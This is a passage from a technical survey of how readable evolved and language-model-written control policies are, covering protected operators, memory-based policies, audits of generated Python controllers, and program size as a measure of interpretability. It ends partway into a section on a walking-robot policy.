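Constants help a reader understand a program only if their values are visible. The xMLC toolkit keeps constants in separate registers that the program cannot overwrite, and stores each instruction as a row of four numbers: two for the registers to read, one for the operation and one for the register to write. A constant such as 0.75 would appear in the row only as the number of its register, so the reader also needs the contents of the constant registers and the numbered list of operations.

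### Operations with special cases

Division by zero and the logarithm of zero are undefined. Evolution will eventually produce programs that attempt both, so designers usually "protect" such operations by choosing a result for the inputs that would otherwise cause an error. *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* (2017) gives the example of returning 1 for any division by zero.

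With this rule, a program that divides a pole's angle of 0.05 by its angular velocity gets 5 when the velocity is 0.01, 1 when it is 0, and −5 when it is −0.01. A reader who knows only ordinary division would not expect the 1. The rule also makes $x \div x$ equal to 1 for every $x$, so evolved programs can use that expression as a constant.

According to *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming*, GP often exploits such rules to fit its training data, and the resulting formulas then do poorly on new data. *SGP-DT* (2020) similarly criticizes the sudden jumps in protected division, and adds minimum and maximum to its function set as safer ways to get abrupt changes. Both papers deal with formulas that predict from data, but GP could exploit the same rules when evolving controllers, because their fitness depends only on the simulated runs.

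Another option is the analytic quotient, which replaces $a/b$ with $a/\sqrt{1+b^2}$ and so never divides by zero. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) uses it because earlier work found that it helps formulas generalise, whereas protected division does not. It has no special cases, but it can give very different results from ordinary division, which makes $a$ ten times larger when $b$ is 0.1, while the analytic quotient leaves it almost unchanged.

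*Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2024) lists all the special cases in its instruction set. The reciprocal returns 20 for any input between −0.05 and 0.05, the square root returns 0 for negative numbers, and the exponential treats any input above 10 as 10. Someone who took "reciprocal" to mean $1/x$ would expect −25 for an input of −0.04, but the program returns +20.

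The programs steer a point through a unit square towards the bottom-left corner, avoiding a smaller forbidden square in the middle. Deproost and colleagues print four programs, each before and after simplification, and give the input range for the simplified versions as −1 to 1. In one case, $-\exp(\max(\dots))$ becomes $-\exp(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the horizontal position. This is correct inside the square, where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1. But if both were −0.5, which is within the stated range, the original would give −1.62 and the simplified version −0.61. A simplified program can therefore give wrong outputs when used outside the range where the simplification holds.

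### Nested functions and conditions

Nesting one function inside another can make a formula look more complicated than it is. In the survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, such nesting made formulas harder for people to interpret. One policy in *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven, 2024) contains $5.47\sin(\sin y_1)$. For any $y_1$, $\sin(\sin y_1)$ is within 0.04 of $0.88 \sin y_1$, so the outer sine does little more than rescale the inner one, yet it makes the formula harder to read.

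Two of the programs from Deproost and colleagues hide a simple rule in the same way. After simplification, the second program sets the horizontal and vertical movements to

$$a_0 = -\cos(\cos x_1), \qquad a_1 = -\big|\cos\big(\max(\cos(-\sqrt{x_1}),\, x_0)\big)\big|$$

where $x_1$ is the vertical position. Inside the square, $\cos x_1$ lies between 0.54 and 1, so $a_0$ lies between −0.86 and −0.54. The same reasoning gives the same range for $a_1$. The program therefore always moves left and down, at between 54 and 86 per cent of the maximum step. The fourth program is identical except that it lacks the absolute value, which makes no difference because the cosine inside it is always positive. The paper lists as two programs what is really one controller.

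"Always move left and down" describes the rule well, but a reader can't tell from it whether the point will avoid the forbidden square. Deproost and colleagues observe that these two programs tend to avoid the square, but from a start at (0.9, 0.9), the fifth step lands inside it, at about (0.52, 0.54). To find this out, a reader must calculate both cosines at every step, because small differences in the two movements determine the path.

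Conditions add another kind of work, because a reader has to follow several possible paths. *New Evolutionary Computation Models and their Applications to Machine Learning* (2021) illustrates LGP with a 15-line program that contains four conditions, several constants and two sines. If the result is in register v[1], a reader can trace backwards from it and remove seven lines. With $u$ standing for v[4] − 4, the remaining lines output $\sin 2u$ if $\sin u \le u$, and $\sin u$ otherwise. The reader then has to recognise that this condition is true exactly when $u$ is zero or positive. Two further conditions decide whether v[4] keeps its starting value or changes to the product of two other registers, so the eight remaining lines stand for four different formulas.

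Deproost and colleagues found that their programs often contained conditions that were always true, such as a test of whether the absolute value of 66.3 is greater than 0. These conditions are easy to remove. Deproost and colleagues also suggest that choosing operations to suit the task would make the programs easier to interpret.

### Constants and units

Evolved constants can be hard to explain even when the formula around them is clear. For a mass on a spring, the best policy without memory that de Vries and colleagues found is $u = -0.61y_2 + x^*$, where $y_2$ is the velocity and $x^*$ is the target position. The first term slows the mass and the second pushes it towards the target. A reader can tell from the formula that a larger constant would slow the mass more strongly, but not why the constant is 0.61 rather than 0.5.

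Inputs in real units give a reader more to go on. The best memoryless policy from the same study for a chemical reactor sets the flow of coolant to

$$u = \frac{T_c^4}{(T_r^*)^3} - T_r$$

where $T_c$ is the temperature of the cooling jacket, $T_r$ is the temperature of the reactor and $T_r^*$ is the temperature it should have. The fraction works out as a temperature, so the formula at least subtracts one temperature from another. A reader may also notice something odd. If the jacket temperature stays the same, a hotter reactor gets less coolant. The formula presumably works because a hotter reactor also heats the jacket, which increases the first term steeply.

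Scaling the inputs hides the physical meaning of a program's constants. Mukhammadnaim's cart-pole settings use a scaling factor of about 92, so a program that compared the scaled angle with 1/8 would have a true threshold of 0.0014 radians, or 0.08 degrees. A reader who did not know about the scaling would take the threshold to be 7 degrees, and might expect the controller to ignore a small tilt that would trigger it.

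### Policies with memory

Some control tasks require memory. If the controller of the mass on a spring can measure position but not velocity, it has to estimate the velocity from earlier readings. In this setting, de Vries and colleagues' best memoryless policy scored −903 (higher is better), their best policy with memory scored −63, and a neural network scored −73. The policy with memory had 21 operations, variables and constants in total, and the network had 195.

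These policies have memory variables, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that change continuously. Evolution produces a formula for each variable's rate of change, written $\dot a_1$ and $\dot a_2$, and a separate formula for the action. The reader therefore sees how quickly the memory is changing but has to work out what it contains. This policy is for springs whose stiffness and damping vary from run to run:

$$u = -a_1^3 - a_2 + x^*, \qquad \dot a_1 = 27.76\,(-a_1 + y_1 + y_2 - x^*), \qquad \dot a_2 = 0.32\,a_1$$

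Here $y_1$ is the position and $y_2$ is the velocity. The equation for $a_1$ pulls it towards $y_1 + y_2 - x^*$, which is how far from the target the mass would be after one more unit of time at its present velocity. The large constant makes $a_1$ catch up with this value almost immediately. The second variable, $a_2$, adds up $a_1$ over time, so the controller pushes against both the predicted error and the accumulated error. Control engineers call the response to accumulated error integral action, and often use it when they do not know the exact properties of a system. A reader trained in control engineering could understand the policy quite quickly.

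The reactor policy is much harder:

$$u = a_1^2 a_2 + 2a_1\log T_r^*, \qquad \dot a_1 = (2.92 - a_1)(u + 2.98), \qquad \dot a_2 = (u - a_2 + 2.37)(a_2 - T_r^* + T_r)$$

De Vries and colleagues interpret $a_1$ as a scaling factor that settles at 2.92, and in their simulations it does. According to the equation, it settles there only while $u$ is greater than −2.98. Below that, the second bracket is negative and $a_1$ moves away from 2.92.

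They interpret $a_2$ as an estimate of the temperature error, but this is also incomplete. The rate of change of $a_2$ is zero when $a_2$ equals $T_r^* - T_r$, but if the first bracket is positive and the reactor temperature stays fixed, any small departure from that value grows. Whether $a_2$ returns to that value depends on how the reactor responds to the coolant, and the policy does not include that response. A reader would need a model of the reactor, or a simulation, to see what this memory variable does.

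Memory variables, like lines of a linear program, can also have no effect. One policy for a swinging two-link arm has three memory variables, two of which have no effect because no other formula uses them. The paper marks these two as inactive. It acknowledges that the relation between memory and action is "not always trivial" to understand, and suggests restricting the action to a weighted sum of the memory variables.

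### Python written by a language model

The richest instruction set in current use is an ordinary programming language. In several recent systems, a language model writes each new policy as a Python function, a simulator scores it, and the model tries to improve on the best functions so far. This replaces GP's random changes with edits by a model trained on a great deal of code. The resulting functions have variable names and comments, which programs evolved by GP normally lack.

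*From Language Models to Control Policies* applies such a search to hot rolling, in which a heated steel slab passes between rollers until it is thin enough. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describes three strategies in words, picks one and writes the code. A simulator runs the code on eight jobs and returns detailed results. Over 52 searches, the best function scored 55.5 on these jobs, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand. On a wider set of 81 jobs, this function exceeded the equipment's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written controller.

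The paper prints a condensed excerpt of this function, without its helper functions. The researchers find three layers of metallurgical reasoning in it:

- **Thickness:** If a single pass can remove everything that is left, the controller does so. Otherwise, the reduction depends on the size of the crystal grains in the steel. If the grains are more than twice the target size, it aims to reduce the thickness by about 55 per cent, because heavy rolling refines them. If they are only somewhat too large, it aims for 33 per cent, and otherwise for about 10 per cent.
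- **Temperature:** If the slab is more than 25 degrees too hot, the controller waits between 5 and 40 seconds, depending on how hot it is.
- **Speed:** The controller rolls slowly when the force is above 70 per cent of a fixed limit and quickly when it is below 25 per cent.

Names such as `grain_size` and `target_temperature` make this account possible. If the same logic used numbered registers, an expert would first have to work out which register held the grain size.

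This function also contains the branch that never runs, which has the comment "CONSERVATIVE: split into two passes". Someone who skimmed the comments would conclude that the controller approaches its target cautiously, but it always finishes as soon as it can.

A more serious fault is harder to see from the function alone, because it depends on a rule in the simulator, which ignores reductions below 1 mm. In one test, the controller had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. When the slab reached 5.400015 mm, the remaining 3.400015 mm was just over the maximum reduction of 3.4 mm, so the function output a reduction of 0.5 mm instead of a finishing pass. The simulator ignored it, the slab's thickness didn't change, and the function repeated the same output until the run ended. The best function got stuck this way on 5 of 42 jobs outside the range of the search. The language model wrote a function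 that got stuck even though its instructions included the simulator's source code.

The researchers built the automated audit because one search produces too many functions to read. It checks the structure of the code, calculates the possible range of each output, specifies 11 requirements for the controller, tries to prove them with the theorem prover Z3, and tests what it cannot prove on 207 inputs. This takes about a twentieth of a second per function. For all 174 functions in the two pools examined, the audit proved that the controller never makes the slab too thin and never sets a reduction that is negative or above the permitted limit. It also found that 53 per cent of the functions never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on the test inputs, which would have taken a person a long time to establish by reading.

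The audit missed the controller that got stuck, because doing nothing breaks none of the 11 requirements. A one-line requirement that the controller make progress would have caught it. The audit's checks for dead return paths raised no warning about the "conservative" branch either.

The audit also had faults. An early version listed 63 functions, including the best one, as proven never to make a smaller reduction when the slab is thicker. But with a target of 5 mm, the best function sets a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm and only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The prover had been using an outdated value for the reduction. For another requirement, the audit had compared a formula with itself, so all 174 functions passed. After the researchers corrected this, the audit could prove the requirement for only 98.

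Using simulation to choose the best of four functions for each job reduced the failures from five to one, but anyone who wants to understand the controller has to read all four.

### How two similar studies support their claims

*Code Evolution for Control* and *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) both evolve Python functions for a simulated moon landing. Both compare these functions with neural networks trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Hu and colleagues also evolve functions for a car-racing game and for cart-pole. Their search gives the language model each policy's score and pictures of what the policy did. A search without these pictures produced a driving policy that got a perfect score but swung well off the track on the last bend.

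| Study | Performance | What it prints | Evidence that people can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Language Models to Control Policies* | 55.5, against 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller | A condensed excerpt | The researchers' own reading |
| *Code Evolution for Control* | 70% successful landings, against 60% for PPO; average reward 144, against 214 | A simplified excerpt | The number of lines |
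| Hu and colleagues | On new test cases, 0.82 against 0.85 for PPO in landing, and 96.4 against 94.5 in racing | The best functions in full | 20 graduate students reported that they understood the code |

The best function in *Code Evolution for Control* has 59 lines and divides the descent into three phases by altitude, each with its own thresholds for speed and tilt. The excerpt is easy to follow, but it leaves out some of the code for rotation and ground contact, so a reader could not use it to predict exactly what the real controller would do. The paper names cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, as one of its measures of interpretability, but gives no values. Its line counts do not quite agree. The text describes a reduction from 80 lines to 59 with a longer search, while the table gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search.

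Only Hu and colleagues asked people outside the research team, who were students with backgrounds in computer science. The students found the comments particularly helpful. The paper does not report asking them to predict an action or find a fault, so we know that the code seemed clear to them but not whether they understood it correctly. Hu and colleagues left GP out of the comparison because it would have needed a specially designed language for each task, so the study does not show whether such functions are easier to read than ones evolved by GP.

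### When names and comments are wrong

Comments can be particularly misleading in evolved code because the search selects for what the code does. A false comment doesn't lower a policy's score, so it can survive just as a useless line can. The functions that Hu and colleagues print contain several false comments.

In the landing function, a branch with a comment about the "right engine" sets the action to 1, but the description at the top of the function lists action 1 as the left engine. Other comments, such as "Increased sensitivity" and "Slightly wider bounds", describe changes from an earlier version, so a reader who has only the final version cannot tell what they refer to.

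The racing function has a line that adds 0.05 to the throttle, with the comment "Gradual increase on straights". But as printed, the function resets the throttle to 0 at every time step, so at normal speed the throttle is 0.05 each time instead of building up. The function also creates a variable called `curbs_mask`, which should mark the kerbs at the edge of the track. It searches for colours with a hue of 180 or more, but the image library's hue scale for this kind of picture stops at 179, so the mask is always empty. No later line appears to use it.

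The worst mistake is in the cart-pole function, which Hu and colleagues describe as more robust and better at handling edge cases than the policy they started from. The function calculates a control value from the pole's angle θ, its angular velocity ω and a few smaller terms, and pushes the cart right if the value is positive. When the pole is leaning by more than 0.15 radians and turning fast enough, a block headed "Safety overrides for imminent failures" adds 30 to the control value if θ × ω is positive or zero, and subtracts 30 otherwise.

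The product of θ and ω is positive whenever the pole is falling outwards. If the pole is falling to the right, adding 30 correctly strengthens the push to the right. If it is falling to the left, θ and ω are both negative, so their product is still positive and the override still adds 30. Suppose θ is −0.16 and ω is −0.5, with the cart at rest in the middle of the track. Without the override, the control value is about −13 and the controller would correctly push left. The override changes the value to about +17, so the controller pushes right and makes the pole fall faster.

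A controller that normally keeps the pole close to upright will seldom reach this block, which may be why the function still came out best despite the fault. A careful reader can find the fault without running anything, by putting a left-leaning pole into the formula instead of trusting the heading. Changing one line so that the test uses only the sign of θ would correct it.

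## Program size as a measure of interpretability

A reader can find a fault like the one in the cart-pole function by checking the code line by line, but this takes longer for longer programs. Researchers therefore often present a policy's small size as evidence that people can understand it. Nobody could work through a very large program in reasonable time, so a very large size is good evidence that people can't understand the policy. Small size is much weaker evidence that they can, because two formulas of almost the same size may differ greatly in how hard they are to follow.

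### Why researchers count parts

Program size is easy to measure because a computer can count the parts of every program that evolution produces, and the count doesn't depend on the reader. Testing interpretability with people takes much longer and can cover only a few programs.

Much of the practice of using program size to measure interpretability comes from symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data. The usual measure is the number of nodes in the formula's tree, where every operation, variable and constant is one node, so $2x + 1$ has five. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) reports node counts "to assess interpretability". *GESR* (2026) compares several methods on problems that all of them solve almost perfectly, and concludes from its method's low node counts that the formulas it produces are concise and interpretable.

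Control researchers make the same inference. In *BASIL*, Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) evolve policies that are lists of rules. Each rule has one or more conditions, such as "the pole's angle is less than 0.1", and the controller takes the action of the first rule whose conditions all hold. The user sets the maximum number of rules, and the search favours policies with fewer conditions. The paper describes this form as "ensuring full interpretability".

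In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) are unusually open about evaluating interpretability by a "quantifiable proxy". They first claim that a class of models, such as equations, is interpretable, and then look for the best model in that class.

### How much performance a short formula loses

The 2017 study by Hein and colleagues shows how well controllers of different sizes perform. Their complexity score gives the parts of a formula these weights:

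| Part | Weight |
|---|---|
| Variable or constant | 1 |
| +, −, × | 1 |
| ÷ | 2 |
| "and", "or" | 4 |
| tanh, absolute value | 4 |
| "if" | 5 |

They took these weights from Eureqa, a commercial program for symbolic regression. They suggest that the experts who will receive a policy could choose the weights, so that the score reflects what those experts find readable, but no experts did so in the study. Some of the weights are hard to defend as measures of difficulty. The absolute value of an angle, $|\theta|$, scores 5, the same as $\theta \times \theta \times \theta$, although most people would find the absolute value easier.

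The team ran the search ten times on each of three tasks: mountain car, cart-pole and the industrial benchmark. The industrial benchmark simulates a plant with delayed effects and random disturbances. Its controller adjusts three settings using the last 30 readings of six quantities, including the load demanded of the plant, its consumption and its wear.

Each run produced a Pareto front, which is the set of formulas that cannot be made simpler without performing worse, or made to perform better without becoming more complex. For comparison, the team trained a neural network policy for each task on the same learned simulator. The table gives penalties on that simulator, where lower is better:

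| Task | Network's penalty | Network's complexity | Median penalty of the evolved formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 41.0 | 1,581 | 41.8 from complexity 5 upwards |
| Cart-pole | 27.1 | 2,471 | 27.5 or lower from complexity 13 upwards |
| Industrial benchmark | 165.5 | 43,617 | Worse than the network, though one run did slightly better |

The difference on mountain car is small. If every run took the same time, penalties of 41.0 and 41.8 would mean reaching the top in about 63 and 65 steps.

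On cart-pole, formulas with a complexity below 5 did much worse than the network. The score of 13, from which they did about as well, is what it costs to add up all four sensor readings with a separate weight for each, provided that one of the weights is 1. Hein, Limmer and Runkler print a formula of exactly this kind, which sets the force on the cart to

$$6.98\,\theta + 2\,\omega + x + 0.94\,v$$

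where $\theta$ is the pole's angle, $\omega$ its angular velocity, $x$ the cart's position and $v$ its velocity. In the 2017 study, the ten runs also agreed closely on which readings to use and on the ratios between the constants. This agreement makes it less likely that a reader is studying an accident of one run.

For the industrial benchmark, the paper prints policies with a total complexity of 21 to 29 across the formulas for all three settings. The network's score of 43,617 is roughly what three networks of 20 units each would score if every unit took all 180 past values as input. That makes 10,800 connections, and each adds four points, one each for the weight, the multiplication, the input and the addition.

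The printed policies have much in common. For example, the formula for the setting called shift always combines the load demand with the value of shift from two to four steps earlier. But the formulas use rescaled inputs, so a load demand of 0 in the formula stands for 55 in the plant's units. A reader has to convert each value, and the complexity score doesn't include this work.

Hein and colleagues then tested the policies on the original simulations, which the learned simulator only approximated. On cart-pole, the median formula beat the network at every complexity from 11 upwards. On the industrial benchmark, formulas also beat the network from 11 upwards. Hein and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned to exploit errors in the learned simulator, which the simple formulas had less freedom to do.

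The 2020 paper reports the same pattern on cart-pole, with a different penalty scale and ten runs of each method. Networks trained by a comparable search had an average penalty of 1.83 on the learned simulator and 2.83 on the original, while evolved formulas averaged 1.88 and 2.71. Keeping a policy short can therefore make it more reliable, even if nobody reads it.

The team also tried evolving formulas that imitated the network's actions. This did almost as well on mountain car and clearly worse on cart-pole, and it failed on the industrial benchmark. A short formula that seems to summarize a network well may still be a poor controller, so program size is informative only alongside a performance test.

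Hein and colleagues, who worked at Siemens, say that experts in industry are more likely to use a controller they can understand, and that a chart of formulas arranged by complexity would help them choose one. These claims are plausible, and the researchers say they based them on experience, but they did not ask any experts in the study to read a formula, choose from the chart or predict what a controller would do.

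### Why programs grow and how to keep them short

Bloat makes programs harder to read. It can also make them slower to run and the search less effective, as *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) notes. One form of bloat is non-effective lines, which a simple algorithm can partly remove. Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) point out in *Less is More* that crossover and mutation, the usual ways of varying programs, replace or stack whole blocks of code, which makes programs grow and works badly when they have to stay small.

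The simplest remedy is a fixed limit, such as the maximum complexity of 100 that Hein and colleagues set. But researchers have to choose the limit before they know how large a good policy needs to be.

Another approach, called parsimony pressure, is to subtract something from a program's fitness for every part it contains:

$$\text{adjusted fitness} = \text{fitness} - c \times \text{size}$$

The constant $c$ determines how much performance the search will give up for a shorter program. In the mountain car results, the penalty was 41.8 at complexity 5 and 41.0 for the network at complexity 1,581, so the network would have the better adjusted fitness only if $c$ were below about 0.0005. Such a value is hard to choose in advance. According to *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012), a constant value gives only partial control over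 average size, and adjusting $c$ during the run gives much tighter control. A milder approach uses size only to break ties between programs with equal fitness.

Treating size as a second objective avoids having to choose $c$. The search looks for a Pareto front of size and performance, and a person then picks a program from it. An engineer looking at the mountain car results this way would see that improving the penalty by 0.8 adds more than 1,500 points of complexity, and would probably decide against it.

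Researchers can also shorten formulas during or after the search. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) presents a method that replaces part of a formula with a simpler part that gives nearly the same results on the data. As with deleting a line from a controller and retesting it on a limited set of cases, the simplified controller may behave differently in cases that weren't tested.

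A more radical alternative is to give up evolution and test all programs in order of size. The first program that performs well enough is the shortest such program in that language. Gumin and colleagues use this method to find behaviours for game characters, and say that one advantage is avoiding bloat.

The drawback is that plain enumeration can reach only very small formulas, because the number of possible formulas grows at least exponentially with the number of operations (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026, *ERBench*). With four operations to choose from, four inputs and no constants, there are 64 formulas with one operation, about 176 million with five, and about 74 quadrillion with ten.

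Many of these programs are duplicates, such as $a + b$ and $b + a$. Gumin and colleagues use dozens of rules to skip redundant programs. One rule excludes "if not b, then A, else B", because "if b, then B, else A" does the same thing. For larger programs, a coding agent based on a language model writes an outline with gaps, which the enumerator fills. Testing in order of size then keeps the code in the gaps short, but not necessarily the outline.

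### How large is too large?

Virgolin and colleagues argued in 2022 that GP researchers who want interpretable models should focus on small ones. Several methods in SRBench, the main benchmark for symbolic regression, produced formulas averaging more than 100 components. The authors considered such formulas "already too large to be interpretable", even though each component was simple.

They base this threshold on their experience, which includes bringing models into clinical practice, and present no experiment to support it. They also call model size and hand-made scores simplistic proxies, and cite as an example the score that Hein and colleagues used. In their clinical work, finding out what users needed took several sessions with them. They recommend user studies and measures that a computer learns from people's judgements, such as the formula that some of them had fitted to survey answers.

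For the latest version of SRBench, described in *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) ran 25 methods 30 times each on 24 datasets. In a closer analysis of half of these datasets, Aldeia reports that most methods produced formulas with fewer than 50 nodes, or components, while some often produced formulas with 50 to 100. FFX and PS-Tree consistently produced much larger ones. *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports average sizes of 8 to 11 for its newer method, compared with 15 to more than 70 for rival neural methods and most GP methods. However, on problems with a known answer, its method scores 6 to 14 points below the best GP methods on $R^2$, a measure of fit with a maximum of 100 points.

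A small formula can still be inaccurate. In the SRBench results, a method called Genetic Engine produced some of the smallest formulas but came 16th out of 25 for accuracy. *SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods on 50 problems with known formulas. It measured "minimality" as the size of the true formula divided by the size of the one found, with a maximum of 1, so a formula shorter than the true one scores 1 even if it is wrong. Average minimality ranged from 0.11 for the worst method to 0.90 for the best. The method with the best minimality also scored highest for matching the true formula, but that score was only 0.48.

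One of the formulas that Aldeia and colleagues print is both short and misleading. The data came from Kepler's work on the planets, and the formula had to predict how long a planet takes to go round the sun from the size of its orbit, $a$. Of the best formulas the benchmark produced, this was the closest to Kepler's law:

$$1.98\tanh(0.66a - 0.56) + 0.78$$

A ten-node formula for a planet's orbital period fits the six data points almost perfectly. But it uses tanh, which levels off for large inputs, so it implies that all very distant planets take almost the same time to complete an orbit, when in fact the time keeps increasing with distance. An advantage of such a short formula is that anyone who knows the shape of tanh can see this fault, but the node count does not reveal it.

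Controllers are harder to judge this way because a task may have many good policies and no single true formula. A researcher can compare an evolved policy with a standard controller or with the shortest known policy, but usually cannot tell whether a shorter one exists.

### The same calculation can have several sizes

A program's size also depends on the notation. Suppose a linear program loads $x$ into a register and then squares the register four times:

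| Line | Instruction | Value after this line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r := x | $x$ |
| 2 | r := r × r | $x^2$ |
| 3 | r := r × r | $x^4$ |
| 4 | r := r × r | $x^8$ |
| 5 | r := r × r | $x^{16}$ |

The program computes $x^{16}$ in five lines. A tree that uses only multiplication needs 31 nodes, 16 for the copies of $x$ and 15 for the multiplications. If the language has a power operation, the tree needs three nodes, for $x$, 16 and the operation. A reader who sees $x^{16}$ will understand it immediately, whichever of the three sizes a paper reports.

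A program can also have more lines than the equivalent formula has nodes. In the small instruction set described earlier, multiplying the cart's position by 0.75 took five lines, while the formula $0.75x$ has three nodes. A 20-line program is therefore not necessarily simpler than a 40-node tree. To compare them fairly, a researcher would have to remove the useless lines and write both programs in the same notation.

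Notation also affects the comparison with neural networks. The mountain car network scores 1,581 when written out as a tree, which repeats the calculation for each unit in the first layer ten times. If each unit's result could be stored and reused, as in a linear program, the same network would score about 620. More than half of its score therefore comes from repetition, but 620 is still far more than 5, so Hein and colleagues' conclusion does not change.

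Benchmarks have had similar problems. In the original SRBench, each method could supply its own measure of complexity, so *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) treats those scores as incomparable between methods. The 2025 version of SRBench converts every formula to the format of SymPy, an algebra program, and counts the nodes. The count still depends on how SymPy represents formulas. For example, it stores $a - b$ as $a + (-1) \times b$, which has five nodes instead of three.

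Studies also differ in whether they simplify a formula before measuring its size. Aldeia and colleagues made only trivial simplifications, because SymPy's full simplification is unreliable and can make a formula larger. The competition described in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) simplified formulas with SymPy first. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to simplify their formulas. Other studies count the bytes in a program's code, so longer variable names can make the same policy count as larger.

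Even with a fixed notation, a node count ignores how the parts fit together. De Franca and colleagues point out that $f(x) + h(x) \times g(x)$, which has eight nodes, can be easier to reason about than $f(g(h(x)))$, which has four. A reader can study $f$, $g$ and $h$ separately in the longer formula, but must work out what each function does to the output of another in the shorter one. In the competition's test on real data, an expert on infectious diseases therefore rated trust in each model separately from its size.

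Program size also misses some of the difficulty of reading the rule lists of Shahnazari and colleagues. The fifth rule applies only when the four rules above it do not, so its meaning depends on all of their conditions. Reordering the five rules could produce a different policy of the same size.

### What a size count can establish

For a program without loops, size limits how many calculations a person has to do to work out one action, so a size count is direct evidence about one part of simulatability. It can show that a reader with a calculator could work through a formula with a complexity of 13 but not a network with a complexity of 43,617. It can also show which of two programs in the same language takes less work, or whether a change to the search has reduced bloat.

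It cannot show whether the parts mean anything to a reader. Hein, Limmer and Runkler also evolved a controller for a physical cart and pole, using data recorded while a person steered the cart with a game pad. It balanced the pole at the first attempt. The formula was

$$25\,\theta_t - \frac{\theta_{t-9}}{0.65 + \omega_{t-8}} + x_{t-7} + v_{t-1}$$

where $\theta_{t-9}$ is the pole's angle nine time steps ago, and so on. With the weights from the 2017 study, its complexity is 14, just one point more than the weighted sum for the simulated cart-pole.

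A control engineer can easily interpret the weighted sum because it has the same form as the output of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that calculates the best weights from a linear model of the system. For the same simulated cart, that method gave $38.8\,\theta + 10.1\,\omega + 2.8\,x + 3.9\,v$. The ratio between the first two weights is 3.8, compared with 3.5 in the evolved formula, so an engineer can see that both controllers weight angle relative to angular velocity in much the same way.

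The formula for the physical cart is much harder to explain, though the paper calls it "human-interpretable" too. Its first term is a strong push that depends on the pole's present angle, as one would expect. When the pole is turning slowly, the fraction is only about 1.5 times the old angle, which is usually small compared with 25 times the present one. But as $\omega_{t-8}$ approaches −0.65, the fraction can become extremely large, and it changes sign past that value. A reader needs to know whether the pole can ever turn at that speed, which depends on the equipment and on how the system scales its measurements. It is also unclear why the controller should use readings from one, seven, eight and nine steps ago.

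Size is an even poorer guide to whether a reader can predict a controller's behaviour over time. The simulated controller acts 40 times a second, so following the weighted sum for two and a half seconds would mean calculating 100 actions and the cart and pole's response to each. An engineer could avoid most of this work by recognising the formula as a standard type of controller and applying what is already known about how that type behaves. A reader without that training would have to do the calculations, even though the 13-point formula is the same.

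## Control policies explained by their own authors

Researchers who evolve a formula are usually the people best placed to recognise a familiar kind of controller in it. They know the task, have watched the controller run, and can study the formula for as long as they like. Many print a policy and explain it, and apart from program size, this is the most common evidence for interpretability.

One of the most detailed examples comes from the work behind the hopper formula quoted earlier. In *Découverte de Politiques Interprétables pour l'Apprentissage par Renforcement via la Programmation Génétique*, Videau (2021) evolved controllers with both tree-based GP and LGP, printed policies for nine simulated tasks and explained two of them at some length. This report of a five-month internship at Inria, a French research institute, was a forerunner of the 2022 paper by Videau and colleagues. It sets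 the demanding standard that a person who reads a policy should ideally be able to work out how the controller will behave.

### A moon lander with two visible faults

Videau's first example is a policy for a simulated moon landing. LGP evolved it, although Videau prints it as two formulas and not as a list of instructions:

$$\text{main engine} = \begin{cases} -0.37y - \dot y + 0.1 & \text{if } y > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{side engines} = 4\,\big(4(\theta - x) - \dot x\big)$$

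Here $x$ and $y$ are the craft's horizontal and vertical position relative to the landing pad, $\dot x$ and $\dot y$ are its velocities, and $\theta$ is its tilt. Videau divides the policy into four parts. In the main engine's formula, the condition $y > 0$ turns the engine off after landing, and the rest slows the craft's descent. In the other formula, $\theta - x$ keeps the craft upright and near the centre, and $-\dot x$ slows its sideways movement.

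A reader can also work out that the side engines steer the craft towards a tilt of $\theta = x + \dot x/4$, because their command is zero there. This tilt is upright when the craft is over the pad and not drifting. Elsewhere the craft leans back towards the pad, and leans more the further away it is.

Videau also found two faults by reading the formulas. The main engine's formula does not contain $\theta$, so if the craft is upside down, the engine fires in the same way and drives it into the ground. The faster the craft falls, the larger $-\dot y$ becomes and the harder the engine pushes. Neither formula contains the craft's angular velocity, so if the tilt equals $x + \dot x/4$, the side engines do nothing, however fast the craft is spinning. Videau predicted that the policy would fail in both situations and confirmed this in the simulator.

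This is the kind of test needed for the strongest claim of interpretability, but it was small. The report doesn't give the number of runs or the starting positions, and the person reading the formulas had also built the system. As remedies, Videau suggests correcting the formulas by hand or adding the difficult cases to the simulation and letting evolution continue.

The same formula can also mislead, because it doesn't show how the simulator responds to its commands. Below a height of about 0.27, the main engine's command is positive even when the craft is not falling, so a reader might expect the craft to hover above the pad indefinitely. It lands because the simulator runs the engine at half power when the command is small and positive, which is slightly too weak to hold the craft up.

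### A shorter policy that is harder to explain

The second example controls a two-legged walking robot with a motor at each hip and knee. Its inputs include the angles and speeds of the joints, the tilt of the body, and the distance to the ground along several lidar (laser) beams. Tree-based GP produced these four commands:

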